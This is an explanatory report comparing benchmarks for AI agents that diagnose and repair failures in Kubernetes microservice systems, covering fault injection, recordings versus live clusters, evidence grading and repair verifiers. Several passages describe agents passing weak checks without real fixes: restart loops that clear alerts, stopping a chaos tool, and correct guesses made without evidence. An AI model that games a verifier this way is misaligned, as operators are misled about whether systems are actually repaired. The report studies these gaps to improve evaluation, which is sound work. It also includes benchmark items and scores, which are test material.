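Builders first need an application, and most have chosen demonstration software. AIOpsLab and SREGym both use Social Network and Hotel Reservation from DeathStarBench, a collection that researchers published in 2019 to study how microservices interact with the hardware they run on. AIOpsLab adds Online Boutique, the shop in the wrong-port example. SREGym adds Train Ticket, a booking system with 40 services, and Astronomy Shop, a web shop built to demonstrate OpenTelemetry, a standard for collecting telemetry. ITBench also uses Astronomy Shop.

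These applications are free and start quickly. Clark and colleagues can deploy a problem on Astronomy Shop in under five minutes on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. Jha and colleagues measured an ITBench cluster for an hour, and it used about two processor cores and 14 GiB of memory.

Demonstration applications are also small. According to Clark and colleagues, companies such as Uber, Netflix and Meta commonly run thousands of services, so an agent there would have far more possible sources of a failure to consider than in Train Ticket. Demonstration applications also lack years of customer data and half-finished migrations, and their source code may well have been in a model's training data.

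Incident-Arena's business applications avoid some of these problems but take more work to set up. SREGym is somewhere in between, because its applications are demonstrations but store data in databases such as TiDB, MongoDB and MySQL, or pass messages through Kafka, a queueing system. Companies run all of these in production, so a fault in the database layer is a fault in real software.

### From an empty cluster to a busy service

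SREGym and AIOpsLab install applications with Helm, a package manager for Kubernetes. A Helm package describes every container with its settings and connections, so the builder can start the application in the same configuration each time.

Databases need more management because they hold data that must survive a restart. In SREGym, programs called *operators* do this work inside the cluster, such as creating and coordinating a database's parts. Operators can also break. In one example, a satellite simulator writes orbit data to TiDB, and the builder misspells the name of the operator's image as `tidb-operatorr`. Kubernetes can't download an image that doesn't exist, so the operator never starts.

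A broken shopping cart service causes no errors if no one uses it, so the builder also needs a traffic generator. AIOpsLab uses wrk2, which can send requests at a fixed rate or replay traffic patterns from industry. Its sample problem on the Social Network application sends 100 requests per second.

SREGym collects telemetry with Prometheus for metrics, Loki for logs and Jaeger for traces. Jha and colleagues say that only about 20% of applications have tracing switched on, so they ran each of ITBench's 21 basic SRE scenarios both with and without traces. Without traces, their best model, GPT-4o, diagnosed 9.5% of the failures and repaired 2.9%. With traces, it diagnosed 18.1% and repaired 20.0%, as calculated from the published averages for both versions together. A benchmark with complete telemetry may therefore overstate how well an agent would do at a typical company.

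The agent then needs tools. AIOpsLab gives it a short list of functions, such as `get_logs`, `get_metrics` and `exec_shell`. It prompts the agent for each action, carries it out and returns the result, so an agent that works differently must be adapted first. SREGym offers its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software, and waits for the agent to submit its answers. This makes it easier to test ready-made coding agents.

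Coding agents may make little use of the telemetry that the builder provides. In SREGym, Claude Code and Codex made only 2–3% of their tool calls to the telemetry systems. They mostly used Kubernetes commands to inspect the cluster and read container logs. Stratus, an agent designed for SRE, made 15–17% of its calls to telemetry tools.

### Injecting a fault and restoring the system

With the service running, the builder can break it. ITBench does this in a fixed order:

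1. The harness deploys the application and its monitoring, and waits until both are ready.
2. It runs a script that injects the fault. One script adds a network rule that blocks port 8080 of a chosen service.
3. It checks that the expected alert fires, such as a high error rate on that service.
4. It gives the agent the cluster's address and login details.
5. When the agent finishes or runs out of time, the harness evaluates the result.
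6. It removes the scenario.

The third step is necessary because a fault doesn't always cause a failure. Kubernetes may restart a crashed program before any customer notices, or the traffic may never reach the faulty part. Without the check, the harness could give an agent a healthy system to diagnose.

AIOpsLab pairs its fault-injection functions with functions that undo them. For example, one function revokes the administrator's rights to a database in Hotel Reservation, and another restores them. Running the undo function also confirms that the failure can be fixed. But it reverses only the injected fault, and the agent may have changed much else in the system, so deploying a fresh system is safer.

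### AIOpsLab and ITBench

AIOpsLab scores agents separately on detecting, locating, explaining and repairing faults. Chen and colleagues ran an early test of detection on seven faults. GPT-4 detected six with ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and four with only a command line. GPT-3.5 detected none. If the agent only had to report that something was wrong, this test is weak evidence of skill, because an agent that always reported a fault would have scored seven out of seven.

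Jha and colleagues introduced ITBench in February 2025 with 94 scenarios, compared with the 10 they counted in AIOpsLab. The 21 SRE scenarios, each in two versions, made up 42 of the 94. Another 50 concerned security compliance, such as checking whether a cluster limits the containers that share their host's network. The last two concerned costs, such as finding out why an automatic scaling rule starts too many pods. They expanded the set to 102 for the final version, published that July.

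The SRE scenarios vary widely in difficulty. Jha and colleagues calculate it as

difficulty = ∛(length of the chain from fault to alert × steps in the repair × number of technologies).

A memory leak with an eight-link chain, a six-step repair and three technologies has a difficulty score of about 5.2. A wrong login setting that also involves three technologies, but has a two-link chain and a one-step repair, scores about 1.8. GPT-4o diagnosed 36% of the easy scenarios, 7.7% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones. It repaired 21% of the easy scenarios, 12.3% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones.

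Overall, GPT-4o diagnosed the failure in 13.8% of its 420 runs and repaired it in 11.4%. The first version of the ITBench paper uses the diagnosis rate as its headline result for SRE. The final version states that agents resolve 11.4% of the scenarios, the same as the earlier repair rate.

Newer agents do much better on these problems. Clark and colleagues moved 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench into SREGym and tested four combinations of agent and model, which repaired between 46% and 83% of the problems. Differences in the mix of problems, the agents' tools and the verifiers may explain some of the increase from 11.4%, but it is probably too large for them to explain all of it.

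Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* also reports newer results, with GPT-5.6 Sol leading at 56.2%. This version tests only diagnosis, and the agent has to name the components responsible for incidents from recordings of them. The metric is "average precision at full recall", which presumably gives credit only to answers that include every responsible component and reduces that credit for each wrong one. The score therefore can't be compared with the repair rates.

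### Defects instead of symptoms

Many benchmark builders inject faults with tools from *chaos engineering*, the practice of deliberately disrupting a system to see whether it copes. Chaos Mesh, for example, can kill pods, delay requests or drop network packets.

Suppose such a tool drops packets on their way to the cart program. Customers can't fill their carts, and the agent sees timeouts in the logs and traces, but no setting is wrong and the code has no bug. Restarting the cart program doesn't help because the tool keeps dropping packets. The only fix is to stop the tool, which wouldn't exist in a real outage. An agent that looks for a defect will therefore fail, while one that stops the tool will pass without doing any SRE work.

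Clark and colleagues therefore inject defects, which then cause the symptoms. In SREGym's version of the wrong-port problem, requests fail because a setting is wrong, and correcting the setting makes them succeed. Some of the team had worked on AIOpsLab or ITBench, and they found that 6 of ITBench's 36 SRE scenarios at that time relied on Chaos Mesh. Cloud-OpsBench uses a similar tool, ChaosBlade.

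Chen and colleagues had already drawn much the same distinction in AIOpsLab. They call processor stress, memory stress, failed pods, aborted requests and delayed requests *symptomatic faults*, and use them for problems where the agent only has to detect or locate the failure. For problems where the agent has to find the cause, they inject *functional faults*, such as the missing database rights. Without those rights, the database refuses requests from the service that looks up hotels near a location, and that service fills its log with errors. The agent has to trace these errors to the database and restore the rights.

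The rule is harder to apply to hardware, because a builder can't damage a disk for every run and has to simulate the damage with a tool. The builder can check whether the environment allows a repair that would also work in a real system. For example, an engineer could respond to a bad disk by moving the database to another machine, but no real-world repair would work against a tool that drops every packet to a service wherever the service runs.

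### Faults from application settings down to the disk

Most of SREGym's 90 problems are based on faults in application settings or Kubernetes, as in the earlier benchmarks. SREGym also injects faults below that level:

| Location of the fault | How SREGym creates it |
|---|---|
| Application | Wrong settings, a missing setting or buggy code |
| Kubernetes | Wrong settings for ports, images or the placement of pods |
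| Operator | A faulty version of the program that manages a database |
| Operating system | Failed *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the operating system |
| Hardware | Simulated disk sectors that can't be read, or overloaded processors |
| Traffic | More requests than the service can handle |

Clark and colleagues make system calls fail with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel, and simulate bad disk sectors with a separate tool. Software faults also have to be realistic, so the builders choose mistakes that engineers might make instead of random values.

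In one hardware problem, some file reads on one machine fail. MongoDB can't read its files and crashes with an "input/output error", which causes the services that depend on it to fail. Three agents attempted this problem three times each, without added noise. A judging model used a checklist to score their nine diagnoses from 0 to 1, and none scored above 0.22. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or poor error handling in the application. None suggested checking the disk, which Clark and colleagues consider a standard response to such errors.

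SREGym also combines faults. In a *concurrent failure*, two independent faults occur together. In one problem on Social Network, a wrong port makes user requests fail and a wrong setting keeps a monitoring program from starting. Users never see the monitoring program, so the agent should repair the port first. In a *correlated failure*, several components fail together because they share a cause or depend on the same component. The agent has to recognise the common cause instead of treating each symptom as a separate incident.

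Builders can create many more problems by combining SREGym's 47 kinds of fault with its 139 components. Clark and colleagues count 3,623 workable pairs, but 3,475 of these (96%) come from 25 general Kubernetes faults that fit every component. Only nine pairs involve a machine's operating system or hardware. Using all these pairs would therefore mostly produce variations on faults that earlier benchmarks already covered, and creating more problems of the new kinds would still take human work.

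### A retry storm in numbers

Some failures, called *metastable failures*, continue after their trigger has gone. Clark and colleagues create one in Hotel Reservation in three steps. They first set calls between services to time out after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. They then raise the traffic to 3,000 requests per second, which leaves the system little spare capacity. Finally, they briefly stress the processors.

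A simplified calculation shows why the system doesn't recover. Assume each request needs one call to a service that can answer 4,000 calls per second, and that callers retry immediately. Normally, every call succeeds within 50 milliseconds, and the service runs at three quarters of its capacity.

During the processor stress, every call takes longer than 50 milliseconds. Each caller gives up and tries again while new requests keep arriving. After 0.1 seconds, the service receives 9,000 calls per second: 3,000 first attempts, 3,000 second attempts and 3,000 third attempts. After 1.5 seconds, the earliest requests are on their 31st attempt, and the total has reached

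3,000 × (1 + 30) = 93,000 calls per second.

When the stress ends, the service can again answer 4,000 calls per second, but 93,000 are arriving, so almost every call still waits too long and leads to another retry. The service may also waste much of its capacity on calls whose senders have already given up. The retries now keep the overload going without any outside cause.

In this model, an engineer could end the storm by cutting traffic below 4,000 ÷ 31, or about 129 requests per second, until the backlog clears. Switching off retries would also work because it would bring the load back to 3,000 calls per second. Even raising capacity to 8,000 calls per second would not help, because the service would still receive more than eleven times that many.

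An agent that arrives after the stress has ended finds no crashed program and no sign of the original trigger. In SREGym's metastable problems, a processor or memory limit also leaves the system vulnerable. This limit produces no error message, so the agent has to look for it in the settings. The agents usually found the harmful application setting, but they never identified both that setting and the limit in the same run. They sometimes restored the service anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the affected programs, which cleared the backlog.

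In another metastable problem, a wrong setting makes programs spend too much time freeing unused memory. One agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services and concluded that a network rule was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction. No such rule existed, and the agent never inspected the memory setting.

For this problem, the builder's software must apply the settings, traffic and stress in the right order, and the verifier must keep checking long enough to distinguish a recovery from a brief improvement. Clark and colleagues schedule all of these from one Python program. They consider ITBench's separate scripts too difficult to coordinate for such failures.

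### Background noise

Minor faults are nearly always present in a large production system. Clark and colleagues imitate them with noise, such as a restarting pod or a few lost requests, that disappears without a repair. In a run with noise, the harness starts two randomly chosen disturbances every five minutes, and each lasts two minutes. The agent has 30 minutes, so it may encounter about a dozen. Builders can create this noise with chaos engineering tools because the agent should leave it alone.

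Agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, whether or not it was noise. In one Astronomy Shop problem, the front end, the part customers use, lacks a setting it needs to send requests. Stratus blamed another service's low memory limit, and Claude Code blamed the tracing system. Neither agent inspected the front end in any run. The memory limit was part of the application, so even a run without added noise contains distractions.

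In a second problem, a database has an invalid password, and a service crashes because it can't log in. Agents often blamed a lack of memory, even though they had seen that the service could reach the database over the network but could not open a connection, which points to the login. One agent repeatedly considered the password but still blamed memory.

### What the agents achieved on SREGym

Clark and colleagues tested each combination of agent and model three times per problem, with and without noise. Diagnosis rates ranged from 38.1% to 72.6% and repair rates from 40.4% to 78.5%. Each cell in the table gives the percentage without noise, then the percentage with noise.

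| Agent and model | Diagnosis | Repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 → 62.6 | 75.6 → 76.3 | 60.7 → 53.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 63.7 → 61.9 | 53.3 → 45.9 |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 → 51.5 | 78.5 → 61.1 | 54.8 → 39.6 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 → 38.1 | 40.4 → 41.9 | 27.4 → 26.7 |

Noise lowered the diagnosis rate of every combination by 2 to 11 percentage points. It hardly affected repair rates, except for that of Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fell by 17 points. Clark and colleagues found that this combination often ran out of time when there was noise. Newer models have since been released, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so current agents may score higher.

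A repair rate alone overstates how often an agent knows what is wrong, because agents could often repair a failure they had misdiagnosed. They repaired the system in 68–89% of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22–62% after a wrong one. In some of the successful runs that followed a wrong diagnosis, they recognised a familiar symptom and applied a remedy that happened to work. In others, they noticed that the failure persisted and tried another explanation.

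Results differ most between old and new kinds of failure. Clark and colleagues divide their problems into 34 from AIOpsLab and ITBench, 43 new ones with similar failures, and 13 with faults or combinations of faults found only in SREGym. The next table shows how often the agents both diagnosed and repaired a problem correctly, again without and with noise.

| Agent and model | 34 earlier problems | 43 similar problems | 13 new kinds of failure |
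|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8 → 52.0 | 70.5 → 56.6 | 28.2 → 48.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8 → 51.0 | 61.2 → 50.4 | 15.4 → 17.9 |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 → 45.1 | 58.9 → 44.2 | 17.9 → 10.3 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5 → 27.5 | 32.6 → 30.2 | 10.3 → 12.8 |

Without noise, all four combinations did far worse on the new kinds of failure. Clark and colleagues conclude that agents don't understand how the application, the cluster and the hardware affect one another. The disk and overload problems support this, but there are only 13 problems in the new group, so each figure is based on 39 runs. Claude Code succeeded in 11 of the 39 runs without noise and 19 with it. With noise, it did almost as well on the new failures as on the earlier ones. Noise is unlikely to make a failure easier to solve, so a difference this large suggests that the figures are imprecise.

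Without noise, Claude Code's decline also came entirely from diagnosis. Its diagnosis score fell from 74.5% on the earlier problems to 38.5% on the new ones, while it repaired 71.6% of the earlier problems and 74.4% of the new ones. The other three combinations did worse on the new problems in both diagnosis and repair.

### How real incidents enter a benchmark

The failures in these benchmarks are reconstructions. Some start from a *postmortem*, the report engineers write after an outage. For ITBench, Jha and colleagues looked for recurring patterns across 105 incidents in IBM's online products. They rebuilt several of these patterns but left out others that were too complex to reproduce accurately.

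In one of the incidents, engineers were shrinking a cluster running the search database Elasticsearch to save money, and they removed healthy machines by mistake. Parts of the data became unavailable, the services that needed them failed, and seven alerts reported high error rates. The incident lasted three hours, and the repair plan had four manual steps and one automated step.

Jha and colleagues turn this report into three possible scenarios: the builder changes the database's address or port, deletes one machine and its storage, or makes part of the data read-only. Deleting the machine is closest to the real incident. Changing the address or port has little in common with it except that services can't reach the database. All three scenarios leave out the maintenance work that caused the outage, which would have been an important clue for the engineers. Elasticsearch isn't among the technologies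 listed for ITBench's 21 basic SRE scenarios, so their results probably don't include this incident.

Builders also base failures on published research. The developers of Train Ticket surveyed engineers in industry and reproduced 22 of the reported failures in the application. For SREGym, Clark and colleagues drew on studies of disk errors, metastable failures in real systems, and common mistakes in application and Kubernetes settings. Such studies show which faults occur in practice and sometimes how often. For example, in a talk on AIOpsLab, Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ghosh and colleagues in which 60% of incidents were related to cloud operations.

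These statistics can help benchmark designers choose faults, but SREGym's overall scores weight every problem equally, no matter how common the failure is in practice. An agent that repairs 75% of SREGym's problems might therefore repair a much larger or smaller share of a company's incidents.

Companies rarely release enough for outsiders to reproduce an outage exactly. A postmortem can be a few pages long, but outsiders would also need the company's software, settings, traffic and often its customers' data, which the company has commercial, legal and security reasons to keep private. Chen and colleagues complain that earlier research relied on proprietary services and datasets, which made its results hard to reproduce. Reconstructed incidents may stay private too. Jha and colleagues released only 11 of ITBench's first 94 scenarios and kept the rest to test agents that other people submit.

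## Should the agent work on a live system or a recording?

Resetting a live system for every attempt takes time, and the same fault may not cause quite the same failure twice. A builder can avoid both problems by producing the incident once, recording it and giving every agent the recording. But then the agent's actions can't affect the system, and builders disagree about how much of an engineer's work such a test still covers.

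Three designs are in use:

| | Telemetry files | Replayed snapshot | Live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Searches files with code or shell commands | Calls diagnostic tools, which return stored answers | Queries the system, changes it and watches the effect |
| Same for every agent | All the data | The answer to each recorded query | The application, the injected fault and the verifier |
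| Different between agents | Only what they choose to read | Only what they choose to ask | Also the severity, timing and spread of the failure |
| Can test a repair | No | No | Yes |
| Examples | OpenRCA, ITBench-AA | Cloud-OpsBench | AIOpsLab, ITBench, SREGym, Incident-Arena |

### Searching files of telemetry

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems, with over 68 GB of metrics, logs and traces. Each failure lies within a given 30-minute window. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) reports that one such window, extracted from all the files, came to about 2 GB. A model can't read nearly that much at once, so the agent has to write code to search it. Depending on the task, the agent must name the faulty component, the reason for the fault, the time it began (to within 60 seconds), or a combination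 of these. An answer counts as correct only if every requested item is right.

When OpenRCA was released, the best agent scored 11.34%. Gopal and Krishnan cite later scores of 34% to 47%, depending on the system, for an agent called RCAFlow. Without its knowledge base, a file of rules for recognising faults, RCAFlow scored 10% to 16%, so much of the improvement came from knowing how faults look in this data.

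*ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) has 59 tasks, 40 public and 19 held back, that use recorded incidents from IBM's ITBench. The agent searches the recordings, which Artificial Analysis calls snapshots, as files from a command line. Its score is the percentage of the components it names that are true causes, or zero if it misses any true cause. If there is only one true cause, an agent that names it and one service that isn't a cause scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch in May 2026 with 47%, and the best score has since risen to 56.2%. Longer searches did not help at launch. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, because models that searched longer tended to add wrong components to their lists.

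OpenRCA 2.0, also from 2026, has 500 recorded cases from demonstration applications such as Train Ticket. Its labels include the root cause and the path by which each fault spread, so a grader can check the reasoning as well as the answer. According to *DataTrace* (2026), which describes a similar method for data systems, many of the correct answers on OpenRCA 2.0 were not properly grounded in the evidence.

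ORCA-bench, a 2026 benchmark of agents' readiness for on-call work, is harder to classify. Cloud-OpsBench (Wang et al.) lists it among the live environments but notes that its agents query a fixed six-day history of telemetry. That history cannot change in response to a repair, so ORCA-bench counts as a recording here.

### How Cloud-OpsBench records an incident

Wang and colleagues object that an agent given files only has to find evidence that someone else has already collected. On a real cluster, it has to decide which tool to use on which component, read the output and decide what to check next. Cloud-OpsBench leaves these decisions to the agent by replaying the output of real diagnostic tools.

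But searching files also involves choices. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on 90 recorded cases from eight public datasets. On average across three models, simple scaffolds that left the model free to investigate ranked the right component first in 65% to 77% of cases, compared with 16% to 53% for published agents that prescribe some or all of the steps. In one case, the decisive evidence was a log message about refused connections to an inventory service, which appeared 43 times before the failure and 609 times during it. An agent whose procedure has no step for reading logs would miss it. Cloud-OpsBench adds a narrower skill, knowing what to query in a Kubernetes cluster.

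Its incidents come from real faults on a cluster of four machines:

1. A language model turns Kubernetes documentation, developers' forum posts and research papers into templates for faults. Reviewers with operations experience check them.
2. A first agent adapts a template to Online Boutique or Train Ticket.
3. A second agent restores a clean deployment, confirms that it is healthy and injects the fault.
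4. A third agent checks that the fault is active, that the component misbehaves and that any expected symptom appears elsewhere in the system. If not, the first agent may revise the plan up to three times.
5. The builders' software runs 12 diagnostic tools on every valid target in the broken system and stores the answers.

The fourth step has the same purpose as ITBench's check that an alert fires. For instance, if the plan is to stop new pods from starting on one machine, Kubernetes may start them on another, so the fault may cause no symptoms. Of 800 plans, 46 never produced stable or diagnosable symptoms. The other 754 became cases, covering 57 types of fault from exhausted quotas to bugs in the source code. A snapshot holds an average of 599 responses for Online Boutique and 1,708 for Train Ticket, and averages less than 9 MiB for either application.

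The agent receives a description of the symptom, the tools, and lists of the components and fault types it may name. It has 20 steps in the main experiment. A diagnosis is correct if both the component and the fault type are right.

### Right answers without the evidence

Each snapshot contains a finite set of responses, so Wang and colleagues could search the whole set for every response that reveals a given fact. They used the results to build an *evidence graph* for each case. The graph lists the facts an investigation should establish and shows which can replace others and which should come first.

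In one case, Online Boutique's currency service receives no requests. Kubernetes sends a service's requests to pods that carry certain labels, and this service requires a label, `env=production`, that its pods lack. The graph has four facts:

- *M₁*: the service has no pods to send requests to.
- *M₂*: the service requires `env=production`.
- *M₃*: the pods lack that label.
- *M₄*: the application's configuration file shows both the requirement and the pods' labels.

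The evidence is complete if the agent establishes

*M₁* and [*M₄* or (*M₂* and *M₃*)].

An agent that finds only *M₁* and *M₂* may still guess the cause, but its evidence is incomplete. It gets full credit for *M₁* and half credit for the part in brackets, so its coverage is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

Wang and colleagues tested eleven models, and average accuracy was 0.59 on Online Boutique and 0.49 on Train Ticket. GLM-5.1 had the highest accuracy on Online Boutique, 0.78, and GPT-5 had the highest on Train Ticket, 0.68. GPT-5 named the right cause without complete evidence in 33.1% of the Online Boutique cases and 29.4% of the Train Ticket cases, nearly half of its correct answers on each.

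Wang and colleagues checked by hand 100 investigations with incomplete graphs, from GPT-5 and two other models. The agent had found a valid alternative route, using good evidence the builders had not thought of, in only 5. In 73, it had stopped at a revealing log message without tracing it to its source. In the other 22, it had guessed from evidence that fitted several causes. The list of permitted fault types probably rewards both habits, since a single log message may leave only one plausible option.

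The missing evidence can matter if the agent must go on to repair the fault. In one Train Ticket case, a service tries to reach its database on port 34001. The agent confirmed that nothing answers there and correctly reported that the port was wrong. It never looked up the database's actual port, 3306, which it would need to repair the service.

### The same incident for every agent

Wang and colleagues argue for recordings mainly because two agents on live systems may not face the same incident, even if the builder injects the same fault. The severity, duration and spread of the failure also depend on the traffic at that moment, the load on each machine, where Kubernetes has placed the pods, and which requests are already being retried. Suppose a builder delays every call to a service by 40 milliseconds, and callers give up after 50. If the service answers in its usual 8 milliseconds, the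 calls succeed, but if it takes 12 because its machine is busier, they all fail. One agent would then have to explain a slight slowdown and the other an outage.

They don't measure how large this variation is, and it surely depends on the fault. A wrong port, for example, blocks every request in every run. Of Cloud-OpsBench's 754 cases, 399 are faults in quotas, scheduling, startup or routing, and most of these should be similarly consistent across runs. Only 76 are performance faults like the delay in this example. Repeating live runs averages out some of the variation, but it cannot give two agents identical observations.

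A recording tests every agent on the same occurrence of a fault. This makes the comparison fair, but the result might differ for another occurrence of that fault, for example if the recorded failure was unusually mild.

Recordings also save cluster time, because every live run repeats the whole sequence from deployment to cleanup. Clark and colleagues needed 2,160 live runs for their SREGym results (four combinations of agent and model, 90 problems, six runs each). If each deployment took five minutes, setup alone would take 180 hours of cluster time. Wang and colleagues ran eleven models on 754 recorded incidents, a total of 8,294 investigations, with no further deployments.

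Cheap, identical incidents make it practical to change one part of an agent at a time. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in five different scaffolds, with a limit of 50 tool calls:

| Scaffold | Online Boutique: accuracy | Online Boutique: complete evidence | Train Ticket: accuracy | Train Ticket: complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Plan-and-Execute | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
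| Reflection | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| OpenCode | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Codex | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The two general coding agents, Codex and OpenCode, gathered complete evidence far more often than the others but were only slightly more accurate. On live systems, differences between the incidents could account for part of such a gap.

Gopal and Krishnan also used fixed evidence in their experiment on OpenRCA. They had a model study past incidents from one deployment of an online marketplace and write rules for telling faults apart, then tested the rules on a second deployment. With identical evidence, the rules raised the share of fully correct answers from 14.1% to 35.9%. Rules that a model wrote from only the fault names and the list of metrics raised it to 19.2%, so most of the gain came from studying past incidents.

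### A study without a live score

In *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents*, Kuvshinova and Jin (2026) tested a diagnostic agent on recordings from ITBench and then tried five scenarios on a live cluster. Alerts from one trial sometimes remained active in the next, and request traces were intermittently missing. Kuvshinova and Jin judged the cluster too unstable for scoring and reported no live success rate.

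In one of the five scenarios, the shop's shipping service has a wrong address for the service that calculates delivery prices. The agent solved this scenario on the recording but failed on the live cluster. In one live trial, a tool truncated its output, which removed the setting with the wrong address. In a later trial, the connection to the tracing system still pointed to a pod that no longer existed, so it returned no traces and no error. The agent then mistook a valid address for a wrong one and blamed the checkout service.

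Some of these problems came from the test setup. A fresh cluster for each trial, as in Incident-Arena, should prevent alerts from carrying over, and SREGym's results show that live scoring is feasible. Other problems were weaknesses in the agent that the recording had not exposed. Engineers' monitoring tools also fail or return partial output during real outages, when an agent that treats missing traces as a sign of health would be unreliable. This scenario is direct evidence that success on a recording need not carry over to a live system, though one scenario can't show how often recordings miss such weaknesses.

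### What a recording leaves out

Clark and colleagues advise builders to use live environments instead of snapshots. They argue that incomplete signals, noise and changing conditions are part of production work. In their view, a snapshot reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs, and does not test whether an agent can form a hypothesis, probe the system and watch how it responds. An agent working from a snapshot also cannot attempt repairs.

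The objection about noise is the weakest, because a recording keeps whatever noise was present and a builder could add disturbances before capturing the incident. Each Cloud-OpsBench case contains a single injected fault, but that was a design choice. The benchmark's timestamped logs and events also show how each incident developed up to the moment of capture, but not what happened later.

Agents also do more with a snapshot than "sorting through logs." In Clark and colleagues' own live runs, 60% to 72% of tool calls were Kubernetes commands that only read information. About 87% of those calls used one of two commands, one that shows the state of components and one that reads their logs. Cloud-OpsBench has recorded equivalents of both.

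The remaining calls are harder to replace. About a fifth of the commands Codex used to change the system started temporary containers, which it used to test the network from inside the cluster. Agents also learn from failed repairs. On SREGym, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a correct one. A recording cannot measure this persistence. It is also poorly suited to failures such as the retry storm, where an engineer may need to reduce the traffic and see whether the system recovers.

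An agent may also make a query whose result was never recorded in the snapshot. Cloud-OpsBench first converts equivalent requests to a standard form, so a differently worded query still finds the stored answer. If there is none, the tool returns an error or an empty result. An error at least signals that the agent should try something else, but an empty result can mislead it, because in a real cluster an empty result is often a clue. In the currency-service case, the agent first has to establish that the list of pods is empty.

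Wang and colleagues limit this risk by recording every valid target and keeping a case only if the stored answers contain all the required facts. This guarantees that at least one route leads to the cause, but an agent that takes another sensible route may still get a false blank. They don't report how often agents asked unrecorded questions, so it is unclear how much false blanks affect the scores.

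The choice of tools can also limit what an agent can investigate. Cloud-OpsBench's 12 tools turn metrics into alerts and provide no request traces, so an agent can't measure where a request slows down. On Train Ticket's hard cases, which are all performance faults, GPT-5 diagnosed none correctly and the best model diagnosed only 29%. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to pods that look healthy and symptoms that spread across many services. The missing measurements may also contribute, in which case the scores partly reflect the limits of the recording.

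### Defects in the recording

A recording also preserves the builder's mistakes. Before choosing their 90 cases, Bi and colleagues screened 542 from the eight datasets, including OpenRCA, OpenRCA 2.0 and ITBench, and only 348 passed. The most common defects were abnormal behavior before the fault began (69 cases) and telemetry with no evidence of the fault (56 cases). If the evidence was never recorded, an agent can't find it elsewhere, and every agent tested on that recording gets the same impossible task. Cloud-OpsBench's check on the running cluster should prevent both defects, but it has to be done while the system is still running.

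Builders can use both. Clark and colleagues point out that SREGym can also generate recorded datasets, so a team could use recordings to compare how well many versions of an agent diagnose faults, then run the most promising versions live. The recordings would be most useful for faults that don't change, such as wrong settings, and the live runs for repairs and for failures that change as the agent works.

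SRE-Marathon, by Tian and colleagues, also makes a live test more repeatable, by injecting faults on a schedule generated from a *seed*, a number that makes a random process produce the same sequence each time. Every agent can therefore face the same faults, drawn from a catalogue of 700, at the same times. The symptoms still come from the running application, though, and once two agents have made different repairs, the next fault hits two different systems.

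## How is a repair to a running system graded?

The builder of a live environment has to decide what counts as a successful repair by an agent. A repair can work at first and fail later, or restore the service but do unacceptable damage. Verifiers for running systems differ mainly in how many of these failures they catch.

### From a silent alert to an undamaged system

The table orders the common checks from weak to strong. Each row assumes that the system has also passed the checks above it.

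| Check | A bad repair that can still pass |
|---|---|
| The alert has stopped | The agent restarted a program that leaks memory, and the leak has not yet filled the memory again |
| Every service is up | All programs are running, but requests go to the wrong port |
| The fault is gone | The setting is correct again, but a backlog of old requests blocks new ones |
| Users are served under load | The correction will disappear at the next restart |
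| The repair survives a restart | The agent deleted customers' data to clear the backlog |
| Nothing else was damaged | The damage is of a kind the builder did not check for |

ITBench counts a failure as repaired when its alert clears. According to Clark and colleagues, a script that uses no model and only restarts pods in a loop passes 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems (44%) but leaves the defects in place. In ITBench's own tests, on a different mix of problems, GPT-4o repaired 11.4%.

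Restarting a service can be a reasonable first step, and engineers often do it to end an outage before they look for the cause. But a verifier that checks only the alert can't distinguish a restart that clears it for ten minutes from a lasting repair.

According to Fu and colleagues, AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is up afterwards. In the web shop with the wrong port, the cart program runs properly the whole time, so this check alone could pass an agent that did nothing.

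SREGym has a separate verification program for each problem that checks that the injected fault is gone and the system has recovered, using the share of user requests that succeed and the state of the programs and the cluster. These checks rule out the restart loop, but Fu and colleagues found no fixed waiting period or restart test in SREGym's description, so a repair that works only until the next restart might pass.

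A verifier can also measure directly what users experience. *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2026) gives the agent a faulty database, a user's complaint and the queries that ran into trouble. After the repair, the harness reruns the queries and compares their performance with that of the same database when healthy. The agent may also rewrite the queries to make them faster. Since a query that no longer does its job could be very fast, a judging model checks that the rewritten queries still mean the same thing.

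Gao and colleagues designed InfraBench around four moments when a repair can fail: immediately afterwards, under continuing load, after a restart, and when someone checks what the agent left behind. Not every task uses all four. Their results suggest that agents often rely on the weaker checks. On a damaged Ceph storage cluster, for example, an agent could repair the visible settings but miss a hidden limit on how fast individual devices recover. Of the 18 combinations of scaffold and model, 15 overlooked hidden settings at least once.

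### Grading a written diagnosis

None of these checks shows whether the agent understood the failure. SREGym's agents often repaired failures they had misdiagnosed, so a benchmark meant to measure understanding has to grade the diagnosis separately.

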